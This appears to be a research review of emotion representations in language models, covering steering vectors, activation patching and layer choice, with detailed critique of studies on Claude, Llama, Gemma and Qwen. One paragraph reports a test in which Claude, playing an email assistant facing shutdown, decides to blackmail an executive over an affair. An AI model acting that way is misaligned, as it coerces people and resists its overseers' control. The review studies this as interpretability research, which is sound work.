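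The emotion was slightly harder to identify without emotion words. The score for separating the eight emotions was at least 0.999 on texts with emotional vocabulary and between 0.933 and 0.989 on the vignettes, which lacked it. The drop was largest in the smallest models. So the models' representations of particular emotions don't depend only on emotion words, which matters for any claim that a reading direction represents anger and not just the word "furious".

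The evidence for two mechanisms is weaker. Telling emotional texts from neutral ones is easier than telling eight emotions apart, and scores on the easier task were already at the maximum of 1.000. A single representation that became slightly less clear without emotion words could lower the score on the harder task and leave the score on the easier one unchanged.

Keeman also tested the two-mechanism account by patching activations from texts with emotional vocabulary into the model's runs on vignettes. In three models, patching between different emotions, such as rage into grief, succeeded in all 17 pairs. Patching between texts with the same emotion succeeded in up to 7 of 8 pairs. Keeman concludes that the patches carried a general signal that the text was emotional, which helped the model name the vignette's own emotion.

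But the study defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the source text. Patching rage into grief therefore succeeded because the model moved towards "rage", so the patch carried the particular emotion, much as in Tak and colleagues' experiment. Keeman's conclusion would follow only if the model had moved towards "grief". Under the stated definition, the results count against the idea that patches transfer only emotional significance.

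The knockout tests switch off one layer's attention or feed-forward block at a time. In the instruction-trained Llama model with 1 billion parameters, switching off attention at layer 9 lowered accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotional vocabulary and by 91.7% on the vignettes. A layer was critical if switching it off lowered accuracy by more than 20%. Twelve of the model's 16 attention layers were critical for the vignettes, but only one was critical for the texts with emotional vocabulary. In the larger models, few or no layers were critical for either set.

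These tests suggest that small models need more of their layers to name an emotion from the situation alone, but they measure only naming. Showing that detection is separate would require a knockout that stops the model from naming emotions but not from detecting them, and preferably another that does the reverse.

### Changing what Claude prefers

Sofroniew and colleagues' preference experiment measured something closer to attitude. They asked Claude to choose between two activities and started its answer with an opening bracket so that the next token would be A or B. Without steering, the activities' Elo scores ranged from 583 for helping someone defraud elderly people to 2465 for being trusted with something important. Formatting data into tables scored 1374.

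Half the activities then received an emotion vector, applied only to the words describing the activity and only in the middle layers. The other half stayed unchanged as controls. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's Elo score by 212 on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against a given alternative would win about 77% of them with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". The larger shift is only about a sixth of the Elo gap between being trusted and helping with fraud.

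The answer is a single letter, so the result can't come from the vectors promoting emotional vocabulary in the reply. It also can't come from the vectors just drawing attention to an activity, because some vectors made activities more popular and others made them less popular. The intervention was also on text Claude was reading, well before it answered.

It is less clear whether the vectors changed Claude's understanding of the activities or its attitude to them. For example, the "blissful" vector could make Claude choose a request to help with fraud more often because Claude mistakes it for a request to help with a charity, or because Claude still recognises the fraud but favours it more.

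The "hostile" replies to the question about explaining science in simple terms suggest that strong steering also affects understanding. At a strength of 0.3, Claude interpreted the question differently, as a demand to dumb the subject down. At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it largely lost track of the question. The preference scores may therefore partly reflect a distorted reading of the activities.

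To test whether steering changes the model's attitude to an activity or its understanding of what the activity involves, researchers could ask the steered model factual questions about each activity, such as who benefits and whether anyone gets hurt, along with the preference question. If preferences shifted at steering strengths that left the factual answers unchanged, that would be good evidence for a change in attitude.

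The science example also shows that an intervention on reading can change the tone of the reply. Claude may have become hostile because it read the user as hostile and responded in kind, or because the vector applied to the user's words carried over into its own writing. We can't tell which from the stories used to build the vector, because they link hostility to a character and not specifically to the user or to Claude.

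## Separate directions for the speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion

The two speakers in a chat can have different emotions, so chats can help to separate the user's emotion from the model's. Sofroniew and colleagues measured their story vectors at different points in chats with Claude. They also built new vectors from dialogues in which they chose each speaker's emotion separately. These experiments are the most direct evidence so far on whether a model uses the same direction to recognise and express an emotion.

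### Readings before the reply begins

The researchers wrote eight messages that should get a reply with a different emotion from the user's. One is the complaint about a useless response. In others, the user is nervous about AI, has been fired after fifteen years, has put their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency, or is ignoring chest pains. Two are milder, one about a boring sales report and one about 3,000-year-old honey that is still edible. All eight end with "What do you think?"

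The researchers took readings at the last full stop in the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", and averaged the readings over the first 20 tokens of Claude's reply. Each correlation in the table is between two of these three sets of readings.

| Readings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| User's message and Assistant colon | 0.11 |
| Assistant colon and reply | 0.87 |
| User's message and reply | 0.59 |

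The emotion vectors that read high in the user's message are a poor guide to those that read high at the colon. Readings at the colon predict the emotions in Claude's reply accurately, before Claude has written any of it. The "loving" vector rose at the colon after all eight messages. Claude seemed to share the user's excitement, but moved towards calm when the user criticised or feared Claude.

The three correlations fit together badly, though. If they all came from the same set of readings, 0.87 and 0.59 would force the remaining one to be at least

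0.87 × 0.59 − √((1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.59²)) ≈ 0.115

The reported 0.11 is possible only because of rounding. Even then, the user's message and the colon together would have to predict the reply's readings almost perfectly, which is hard to believe for 20 sampled tokens. The 0.11 probably comes from a different selection of emotions or from readings on a different scale. The comparison between 0.87 and 0.59 is safer because both come from the same analysis.

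These correlations also seem to pool many emotions, which could inflate them. Some vectors may read higher than others whatever the text. If "loving" is high and "spiteful" is low at the colon and in the reply after every message, the correlation will be high even if the readings at the colon don't predict how one reply differs from another. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found large offsets of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 27B. A stricter analysis would test each emotion separately, for example by checking whether the messages with the highest "afraid" readings at the colon also get the most fearful replies.

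The Tylenol test avoids part of this problem. Only one digit changes between the messages, so a constant offset can't explain why the "terrified" reading at the colon rises with the dose. But the test doesn't compare readings at the colon with readings in the reply.

Individual transcripts show the same separation between turns. In one, a user gushes about talking to an AI and Claude answers warmly. The "happy" vector is active on both turns, but the "calm" vector is essentially inactive on the user's message and becomes active at the colon before Claude's measured reply and during the reply itself. In another, a user asks Claude to check a contract they forgot to attach. The "surprised" vector's activation is minimal on the request and jumps when Claude works out that the file is missing.

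### One vector for several people

These readings could mean that Claude has one anger vector for users and another for itself, and that the story vectors partly capture both. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for this kind of link between an emotion and a particular person in texts about two other people. They wrote 16 scenarios in which two people feel different emotions, such as one friend who is calm and another who is furious, followed by a sentence that mentions both people again.

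The matching vectors respond straight away at the emotion words. When a word such as "her" later refers back to the calm friend, the "calm" reading starts low in the early layers and rises in the later ones, while the reading for the other friend's emotion stays low. Claude therefore keeps track of who feels what without needing a separate "calm" vector for each person. When a person comes up, it seems to retrieve that person's emotion, presumably through attention, and represent it along a shared vector.

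The clearest example of one vector covering both reading and writing comes from a test in which Claude plays an email assistant called Alex. Alex learns from company emails that it will soon be shut down, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. As Sofroniew and colleagues describe in their summary of the work, the "desperate" vector is active while Claude reads the executive's plea to a colleague to keep the affair secret. It then becomes active during Claude's own reasoning, spiking as Alex notes how little time is left and decides on blackmail. (They ran this test on an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.)

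A story vector doesn't always track the speaker's emotion. In the Tylenol test, the "terrified" vector also rises on the user's own words, even though the user is cheerful. The researchers therefore describe the vectors as tracking the "operative" emotion, the one most relevant to the current text and to predicting what comes next. In an ordinary angry complaint, that is usually the speaker's emotion.

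### Four vectors from two speakers

To separate the speakers properly, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI. They gave each speaker a randomly chosen emotion, so an excited person might talk to a melancholy AI. They told the model to write 6–10 exchanges and make the emotions obvious from tone and word choice, without using the emotion words or their synonyms. They then relabelled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant".

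They averaged activations separately over the two speakers' turns, and grouped the dialogues either by the user's emotion or by the Assistant's. This gives four vectors for each emotion:

| | Measured on the user's turns | Measured on the Assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The random pairing is what makes the comparison informative. Suppose that an activation on the Assistant's turn is roughly

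h = p(Assistant's emotion) + o(user's emotion) + everything else

Dialogues with an angry Assistant have about the same mix of user emotions as the other dialogues. Subtracting the average over all Assistant emotions therefore cancels o and leaves the part of p specific to anger. Grouping the same activations by the user's emotion instead cancels p and leaves the part of o specific to anger. Without random pairing, the two speakers' emotions could be impossible to tell apart. For example, if every angry user were paired with an apologetic Assistant, the user's anger and the Assistant's apology would have the same vector.

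This method does not force p and o to point in different directions. If a model represented only that someone in the conversation was angry, its anger direction would be the same for both.

Claude had two sets of directions, one for the present speaker's emotion and one for the other speaker's. The present-speaker vectors were highly similar across turns, so the user's anger on the user's turn and the Assistant's anger on the Assistant's turn lie along nearly the same direction. The other-speaker vectors were also highly similar to each other. But a present-speaker vector and an other-speaker vector for the same emotion, measured on the same turns, were nearly orthogonal.

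The two sets of vectors lie along different directions, but the emotions relate to each other in much the same way within each set. The researchers calculated the cosine between the vectors for every pair of the 171 emotions in each set. Two emotions with similar present-speaker vectors tend to have similar other-speaker vectors too.

An exchange in which an angry user gets a calm reply should therefore look like this, in idealised form:

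| | Present-speaker anger | Other-speaker anger |
|---|---|---|
| User's angry message | High | Low |
| Claude's calm reply | Low | High |

Claude uses the same direction to represent anger when it reads an angry message and when it writes an angry reply. But while it writes a calm reply, it represents the user's anger along a different direction.

Researchers could get a reading direction for the user's anger from activations on either the user's angry message or the reply that follows it. The two directions would be nearly at right angles, and only the one from the message would be a good candidate for making Claude sound angry.

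### How much the shared direction shows

Part of the match between the two speakers' turns may come from wording alone. Each vector is an average over whole turns, and an angry turn contains angry words whoever wrote it. The high cosine shows that Claude represents angry text similarly in either speaker's turn, but not that the same direction determines the tone before the angry words appear.

The readings at the colon help fill this gap, because Claude hasn't written anything at that point. But the researchers took those readings with the story vectors, so the argument depends on how closely the story vectors match the present-speaker vectors.

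The story vectors match the present-speaker vectors well but far from perfectly, and lie closer to them than to the other-speaker vectors. On the twelve messages that imply an emotion without naming it, readings from one set of vectors accounted for 66% of the variance in readings from the other, averaged over emotions. Across 6,300 transcripts of Claude's own behaviour, the average correlation between the two sets of readings was 0.65, which corresponds to roughly 42% of the variance.

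Agreement was much lower for "calm" and "loving". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest this is because people express these emotions differently in dialogue than in stories. These are two of the emotions that a polite reply to an upset user is most likely to express, and "loving" gave the most consistent result at the colon, so the colon test is worth repeating with the present-speaker vectors.

The Assistant's turns in the dialogues also differ from Claude's usual replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both sides of these conversations as instructed, and its normal replies to users are rarely spiteful or desperate. The vectors show how Claude processes an emotional Assistant's words, which may differ somewhat from how it prepares an emotional reply unprompted.

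### Users, assistants and other characters

The split between the present speaker and the other speaker remained when the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names such as "Person 1" and "Person 2". They ran this test because chat training teaches models to treat the user and the Assistant very differently, which could have produced the split. They tried the dialogues both as plain transcripts and as stories that the Assistant was telling a user, and both versions gave vectors very similar to the originals.

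Claude therefore seems to organise emotions by whether they belong to the speaker or the other person, whoever those two are. This makes sense for a model that first learned from novels, plays and forum threads, where predicting a character's next line requires knowing how that character feels and what they are responding to. Sofroniew and colleagues found no significant vectors specific to the user or the Assistant, though they say they can't rule out an Assistant-specific representation that their method missed.

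*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that a bias linked to the Assistant's preferences is already present on the user's turn. The bias appears during direct preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour some responses over others. One explanation discussed in the paper is that training extends the Assistant's character beyond its own turns, so that it affects how the model represents the other speaker. The finding concerns harmlessness, but if something similar happens with emotion, activations on a user's angry message might already include some of the Assistant's reaction to it.

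The dialogue vectors are compatible with this. One of the two other-speaker vectors measures the Assistant's emotion on the user's turns. The user always speaks first, and nothing in that opening turn reveals the emotion the Assistant will have, so the vector must come from later turns, after the Assistant has shown its emotion. It can capture Claude's memory of how the Assistant has been behaving, but it wasn't designed to capture an immediate reaction to the user's words.

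### Steering a reply to "Hi, Claude."

If the other-speaker vectors represent someone else's emotion, adding one should make Claude respond to that emotion rather than express it. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with the message "Hi, Claude.", which contains no sign of how the user feels. They steered for up to 50 tokens, using present-speaker and other-speaker vectors that both came from the Assistant's turns.

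| Emotion | Reply with the present-speaker vector | Reply with the other-speaker vector |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | Doesn't know what to do or whom to tell, and asks for help | Tells the user they are safe |
| Nervous | Isn't sure whether to say anything | Tells the user not to worry and offers help |
| Sad | Talks of being tired of feeling so much | Asks how the user can endure that kind of pain |
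| Desperate | Begs to leave for a sick son's school | Offers help, then tells the user to refuse its instructions |
| Angry | Repeats "wanna know what I'm gonna do?" | Says it understands the user is upset, and apologises |
| Calm | Offers help in a slightly garbled sentence | Gossips sarcastically about people who are "just friends" |

The replies for fear and nervousness fit the prediction very well. Each present-speaker vector makes Claude express the emotion, and each other-speaker vector makes it reassure a user who has only said hello. The results for sadness also fit.

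For anger, the apology is clear, but in the present-speaker reply Claude just repeats a garbled phrase. The phrase might pass as a threat, but it isn't clearly angry, so the evidence that present-speaker anger makes Claude sound angry is weaker than the corresponding evidence for fear. This weakness matters because anger is the emotion for which recognition and expression most often need to differ.

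Several other replies fit poorly or hardly make sense. With the other-speaker vector for surprise, Claude introduced itself as a chauffeur at a luxury car dealership. With the one for guilt, it seemed to start a text adventure game. With the one for love, it said how much it missed a woman who used to hold it close. This reads more like grief for someone who has died or left, though the researchers take it as suggesting compassion. They then examined happy, loving, proud, angry, afraid and nervous, because these six of the twelve emotions had shown clear effects on behaviour.

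Some of the strangeness may come from the set-up. Even without steering, the model greeted the user and then started writing the user's next message, about a riddle. The published examples also include no random directions for comparison, although a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce an apology with the anger vector and reassurance with the fear vector. There is only one reply per vector, all to the same prompt, so we can't tell how often an other-speaker vector has the expected effect.

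The other-speaker vector for anger comes from the Assistant's turns in conversations with an angry user. It carries information about anger, but adding it to Claude's activations makes Claude apologise. The linear argument about steering predicts something close to this, because the vector was computed from activations between angry messages and soothing replies.

### Representing anger or preparing an apology

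The other-speaker vector for anger might therefore represent the user's anger, the Assistant's reaction to it, or both. To investigate, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the present-speaker vectors most similar to each other-speaker vector. These are the results for anger and fear:

| Other speaker's emotion | Most similar present-speaker vectors, with cosines |
|---|---|
| Angry | Sorry 0.355, guilty 0.338, docile 0.332, regretful 0.305, nervous 0.302, self-conscious 0.298 |
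| Afraid | Valiant 0.268, paranoid 0.251, vigilant 0.219, defiant 0.217, trapped 0.205, afraid 0.205 |

The list for anger looks like the response of someone who wants to placate an angry person. The list for fear is more mixed. "Valiant", "vigilant" and "defiant" suggest protecting a frightened person, while "paranoid", "trapped" and "afraid" suggest becoming frightened too.

The last cosine in the table, between the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for fear, is 0.205, which is well above chance. The two fear vectors are therefore related, though they point in largely different directions. This also qualifies the finding that the two kinds of vector are nearly orthogonal.

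The other-speaker anger vector has a cosine of 0.355 with the "sorry" direction, so about 13% of its squared length lies along that direction. Adding the anger vector also adds some "sorry", and that part alone might be enough to make Claude apologise. If so, we could learn little from the steering result about whether the rest of the vector represents the user's anger.

The result for nervousness counts against this explanation. The present-speaker vectors closest to the other speaker's nervousness vector are "impatient" (0.331), "grumpy" (0.315) and "irritated" (0.301). If these similarities determined the effect of steering, Claude should have been impatient with the user, but it told them not to worry. The vectors closest to the other speaker's happiness vector include "disgusted" and "horrified", but the steered reply was cheerful. At least for these two emotions, similarity to present-speaker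 vectors poorly predicts how Claude will respond.

Researchers could test this directly by removing the part of each other-speaker vector that lies in the space of present-speaker vectors and steering with what remains. If Claude still apologised, the apology would have to come from later layers responding to a signal that the user is angry. If Claude stopped apologising, it would seem more likely that the original vector represents a prepared reaction.

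The model writing the dialogues may also have followed its instructions better for some pairs of emotions than for others. It is easier to write a guilty AI talking to an angry person than a blissful AI talking to an angry person. If the AI slipped into apology in a fifth of the dialogues with an angry person, whatever emotion it had been given, the average activation across all the dialogues with an angry person would move a fifth of the way towards "sorry", and the other-speaker anger vector would include that shift. Sofroniew and colleagues raise this concern, and add that because Claude wrote the dialogues, any such bias may still reflect the emotional responses that Claude expects.

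The researchers also looked for a general pattern across all 171 emotions. They had Claude rate each emotion word from 1 to 7 for valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how intense it is). For the 45 words that also had human ratings, Claude's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.92 for valence and 0.90 for arousal. For each other-speaker vector, the researchers averaged the ratings of the present-speaker emotions, giving more weight to emotions whose vectors were more similar to it. These averages estimate the valence and arousal of the reaction that goes with each emotion in the other person.

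For arousal, the correlation between the other person's emotion and this estimated reaction was −0.47, so intense emotions in one speaker tend to go with subdued ones in the other. The researchers suggest that Claude may use these vectors to regulate a conversation, for example by becoming calmer when the other person is agitated. But the correlation accounts for only about 22% of the variance, and there are clear exceptions. For example, a frightened speaker goes with "vigilant" and "paranoid", neither of which is subdued. The pattern could also come from the dialogues, because a writer who has to make two different emotions obvious may exaggerate the contrast between them.

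For valence, the correlation was 0.07, so there was no general tendency to match or oppose the other person's mood. But reactions differed by emotion. The other speaker's pride was associated with "amazed" and "thankful", while the other speaker's love was associated with "grief-stricken" and "heartbroken".

These are all relationships between vectors, and the researchers didn't measure arousal during real conversations. To show that Claude regulates emotion this way, they would need to find that an agitated user raises the other-speaker reading and that suppressing it makes Claude's replies less calm.

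### Tests in other models

No one seems to have replicated the split between the speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion in another model. Researchers have replicated other parts of the study, but those results would probably look much the same with or without the split.

The most thorough replication attempt is Hollowell's, on Gemma 2 27B, a base model, which has not been trained to act as a chat assistant. Hollowell followed every published detail of the story method. As in the smaller check on six Gemma 2 models, the main axis of variation resembled Claude's and correlated with human ratings of pleasantness (r = 0.72). A second axis correlated with human ratings of arousal (r = 0.67), almost the same as in Claude, but only in later layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated.

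Hollowell's finding of a similar geometry in a base model is good evidence that the arrangement of emotions doesn't depend on chat training or on being Claude. It also makes an assumption in the original study more plausible, although Hollowell's model comes from a different family. The original study used one set of vectors to compare Claude before and after its chat training, which assumes that the directions stayed the same. At the colon after "Assistant", the readings from the two versions correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones.

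However, the geometry doesn't show whether Gemma separates the speakers. In Claude, the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors have similar internal arrangements, so finding that arrangement in one set of vectors doesn't show whether a model has a second set. Hollowell left steering and tests of the Assistant out of the study, and the results on named people have not been replicated either.

Hollowell tested the twelve messages that imply an emotion, taking readings at the end of the user's message instead of at the colon. The intended emotion didn't rank first for any of them in the raw readings. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average reading, the intended emotion was in the top 15 for all twelve. Hollowell treats this as a clue rather than a finding, because the correction came after the original test failed.

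*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) also found a main axis that tracks pleasantness in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. According to Hollowell, the paper's arousal results depended heavily on which set of stories was used, with peak correlations of about 0.2 on one set and 0.4 on the other. This is a reason to be cautious about the arousal pattern between speakers in Claude, which comes from a single set of dialogues.

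In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong (2026) repeated the earlier experiments, including the twelve messages and the choices between activities, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The intended emotion had the highest reading for nine of the twelve messages. As in Claude, the readings also tracked which activities the model preferred.

Steering with emotion vectors shifted Llama's preferences in the opposite direction from Claude's. Vectors associated with activities Llama liked tended to make it like activities less (r = −0.96), and only 3 of 35 vectors moved preferences in the expected direction. The effects were tiny, at −4.6 Elo points for "content" and +0.7 for "hostile". Hong attributes the reversal to safety training, because positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which lowered the average.

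The speaker split may be more robust than this, since predicting almost any dialogue requires telling one person's anger from another's. But a model could do this without two sets of directions, for instance by storing the user's anger at the user's tokens and looking it up when needed. Gemma 2 also comes in instruction-trained versions, so researchers could repeat the dialogue experiment in both those and the base model, ideally with conversations that people wrote.

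## The layers where emotion is best read and best steered

Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their readings from one mid-to-late layer of Claude, but they also computed emotion vectors at other layers, where the same text can give quite different readings. Readings in early layers mostly follow the emotional connotations of the current words, while those in later layers follow the emotion that is relevant to what comes next.

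### How the readings change with depth

In one pair of messages, a user says that things with their partner have been really good lately in one message and really hard in the other. Both messages then describe the same anniversary party in the same words. In early layers, the "happy" readings differ at "good" and "hard" but are nearly identical for the party. In late layers, some of the difference persists through the party sentence. At the colon after "Assistant", the "happy" reading is much higher for the couple who are doing well.

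The Tylenol messages differ only in one digit of the dose. At that digit, the "terrified" reading does not clearly differ between messages in early layers. The difference grows in later layers as the model combines the dose with the rest of the message, and it is largest at the colon.

Part of this pattern comes from word order rather than layer depth. The drug's name follows the digit, and the model can't use later tokens when processing earlier ones, so no layer could recognise an overdose at the digit. The number of layers it takes to recognise the danger can only be measured at later tokens.

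Negation gives a similar result. At the emotion word, early layers give a positive reading whether the user reports feeling the emotion or *not* feeling it. In late layers, the reading stays high if the user reports feeling the emotion and falls to almost zero if they report not feeling it. At the colon, neither the emotion nor the effect of "not" shows up until the later layers. But early layers do distinguish the two messages at "now", the last word of the user's statement. It isn't obvious why they would do so there and not at the emotion word, since "not" comes before both.

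An "angry" vector from an early layer may therefore detect little more than angry words, while one from a later layer, read at the colon, is a better guide to the upcoming reply. Claude's chat training changed the readings at the colon more in later layers, which is some evidence that those layers prepare the reply. But each layer builds on the ones before it, so small changes could add up with depth whatever the later layers represent.

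### Readings that predict a choice without affecting it

Sofroniew and colleagues repeated their experiment on Claude's preferences at different layers, using the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors. The correlation between the vectors' readings and Claude's preferences hardly changed from layer to layer, but steering with the vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

The failure in late layers is easier to explain. Claude answers at a later position than the steered words, so steering can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer carries information from those words to that position. Once attention has carried that information, changing the words' activations no longer affects the choice, even though the activations still predict it. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that attention heads in the middle layers may select the preferred option based on how pleasant the emotion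 vectors active for it are.

In early layers, the correlation may come largely from wording. "Defraud" and "terrorist attack" are unpleasant in almost any context, and Hollowell found that even Gemma's token embeddings contain information about pleasantness. Such information could predict Claude's preferences even if it isn't in a form that the middle layers use. However, these results cover only two vectors, both with unusually strong links to preference.

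### Three models that process text, sound and images

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared the best layers for reading emotion with the best layers for steering it in Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5. This is a different group from the one that traced emotion circuits in Llama. The models are omni-modal, meaning they process text, audio and images in one residual stream.

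The researchers used 375 samples, with 25 for each combination of five emotions (anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness) and three kinds of input (text, audio and images). To read emotion, they averaged the activations over each sample's tokens and rescaled them so that a few large axes wouldn't dominate. They then trained a linear classifier on audio or images and tested it on text, so it had to rely on something the kinds of input share. In Qwen, the classifier identified the emotion of about 56% of the texts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

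For steering, they built a vector at each layer from the difference in means between emotional and neutral samples, with the two main axes of variation in the data removed. They scaled each vector to 12% of the activation's length and added it at its layer. A separate emotion classifier, based on a small version of RoBERTa, scored the models' responses to neutral prompts. They measured the effect of steering as the change in the classifier's average probability for the intended emotion.

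In Qwen, the classifier for reading emotion worked best at layer 27, the last of 28 layers numbered from 0. The table shows the effect of steering towards joy at that layer and at other layers, on 30 prompts.

| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 only | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
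| 27 only | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |

At layer 27, the joy vector had no more effect than a random one.

### The 26-fold gap

Wang and colleagues describe steering in the mid-to-late layers as about 26 times stronger than steering at layer 27, the best layer for reading. This figure is the effect of steering at four layers (0.549) divided by the effect of steering at layer 27 alone (0.021). Each of the four pushes is as large, relative to the activation, as the one at layer 27, so the total push could be up to about four times as large.

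Layer 18 alone is a fairer comparison. Its effect is about seven times that of layer 27, with an interval that just includes zero.

The researchers argue that the choice of layer matters more than the number of layers. Moving from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplies the effect by seven, while going from one layer to four multiplies it by less than four. But the move adds 0.13 to the probability of joy, and the extra layers add 0.40. The ratios are also unreliable because the effect at layer 27, estimated at 0.021, could be zero or much larger. If it were at the top of its interval, the 26-fold gap between layer 27 alone and four layers would shrink to about fourfold.

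A larger test gives better evidence that the choice of layer matters. Wang and colleagues steered each of Qwen's 28 layers separately, generating 16,800 responses. The effects were near zero in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27, and peaked at layer 18 for joy (+0.194), layer 17 for anger (+0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (+0.040). Each peak is the highest of 28 noisy estimates, so the true effects are probably somewhat smaller, but the three peaks are encouragingly close together.

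The results are also much stronger for joy than for other emotions. Steering at four layers raised GPT-5.5's joy scores for responses to 150 prompts by 0.246, but its sadness and anger scores by only 0.023 and 0.024.

Other studies also found an advantage in steering several layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards happiness at one layer changed the probe readings there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and didn't affect the output. When a range of layers was steered, the effect lasted to the end. In preliminary tests on Moshi, Kuli got better results from spreading the steering over three layers than from concentrating it. However, Choi and Weber found that steering a large fraction of Llama's layers always made its output incoherent.

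### Why the last layer may be too late

Wang and colleagues suggest that an emotion can be easy to read in a late layer but hard to change there, because little computation remains. In Qwen, they checked the timing by multiplying each layer's activations by the model's output weights, as if the model had stopped at that layer. They put the steering peak at layer 19, and the probe had reached 95% of its peak accuracy by layer 20. The word for the intended emotion typically entered the 50 most likely words at layer 23. On this account, steering works best when the activations already carry the emotion but the output word isn't yet settled.

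The paper gives Qwen's steering peak as layer 18, 19 or 20 in different analyses, so this timing is only approximate. One of the paper's tests required the peak to be within four layers of layer 23, which is true of layer 19 but not of layer 18.

The 95% figure also makes the mismatch look smaller. In Qwen, emotion becomes almost fully readable at about the depth where steering works best, and it stays readable after steering has stopped working. Probe accuracy and steering effect were positively correlated across layers, at 0.45 in Qwen, 0.55 in Phi-4 and 0.36 in MiniCPM. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to call it a mismatch if either the correlation was below 0.30 or the peaks were at least five layers apart. All three models met only the second condition.

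The failure at layer 27 could also come from a poor vector, because the researchers built a new vector at each layer. Their joy vector worked no better than random directions at layer 27, but a different one might have worked there. Yong and colleagues did make Qwen2.5-7B's replies more emotional by steering its final layer.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* gives some reason to doubt final-layer vectors. In SmolLM2, another small model, it found that vectors for different emotions were almost the same in the last layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.930, and much less alike halfway through the model. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by adding one vector, such as the joy vector from layer 18, at every later layer.

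The reading and steering peaks also come from different formulas. Sadeghi and Becker found a gap between the best detector and the best steering direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, so this gap may explain some of the distance between Qwen's peaks. A cleaner test would use the same vector for reading and steering at each layer.

### The model with the reversed order

The best layer for reading emotion came after the best layer for steering it in Qwen and Phi-4, but before it in MiniCPM. The numbers in brackets in the table are each layer's depth as a fraction of the model's total depth.

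| Model | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) |

Wang and colleagues call the range from 0.48 to 0.74 an architectural invariant, which is a strong claim to base on three models. If each model's steering peak were at a random depth, all three would fall within a range this narrow about one time in six.

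MiniCPM's steering peak is also doubtful. Steering the model towards joy at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 together changed the probability of joy by only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero. A change of about the same size in Qwen's last layer was counted as no effect. If steering hardly works in MiniCPM, the location of its peak may be mostly noise.

To predict the best layer for steering, the researchers proposed a formula with two factors:

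effect(L) ∝ max(0, p(L) − θ) × max(0, N − L − τ)

Here p(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, and N is the last layer. Under the formula, steering has an effect only if the accuracy exceeds θ and more than τ layers remain. The researchers chose θ and τ separately for each model. The formula predicted layer 20 for Qwen, which was correct, and layer 16 for Phi-4, which was off by one. These successes are weak evidence because the formula has two adjustable numbers and predicts only one layer per model. The fitted value of τ also differed between the models, at 0 for Qwen and 14 for Phi-4, so the formula doesn't give a consistent estimate of how much computation steering needs.

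For MiniCPM, the formula predicted layer 10 instead of layer 19. No choice of θ and τ could have fixed this, because the formula can never put the steering peak after the reading peak. After the probe's best layer, the first factor can't rise above its value there, and the second can only fall or stay at zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that steering can take effect in MiniCPM only from some minimum depth, even if the emotion is readable earlier.

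Something similar may happen in speech generation. *CoCoEmo* (2026) examines IndexTTS2, a text-to-speech model that receives an emotion signal along with the text. Emotion is easy to read in the model's early layers, but steering there is weak. *CoCoEmo* attributes this weakness to the emotion signal, which can override the steering. Steering worked better in the middle layers.

In speech recognition models, the layer where a characteristic is best read is not always a good guide to where it is best steered. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) studied directions for speakers' characteristics, not their emotions. For sex or gender in Whisper, probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and the benefit of steering at layer 23, and the two were almost uncorrelated across layers (0.004). For age in HuBERT, the peaks were at layers 13 and 12, and the correlation was 0.64.

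Even within a model, the best layer for reading can depend on the emotions involved. Kuli's probes separated anger from surprise best at layer 11 of Moshi, but anger from happiness best at layer 27.

### Pleasantness in Apertus and Gemma

Van der Ben and colleagues compared Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B and showed that two models can develop the same structure in very different ways. They gave each model two sets of 1,539 stories, one written by Apertus and one by Gemma, with nine stories for each of 171 emotions. At each layer, they found the main axis along which the emotion vectors varied and correlated it with human ratings of pleasantness.

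| Model and stories | Early layers | Around the change | Peak | Last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, own stories | 0.02 (layer 10) | 0.31 to 0.62 (layers 19 to 20) | 0.72 (layer 23) | 0.59 (layer 31) |
| Apertus, Gemma's stories | 0.09 (layer 10) | 0.20 to 0.57 (layers 20 to 21) | 0.76 (layer 31) | 0.76 (layer 31) |
| Gemma, own stories | 0.67 (layer 4) | 0.83 to 0.14 (layers 16 to 17) | 0.83 (layer 16) | 0.18 (layer 40) |
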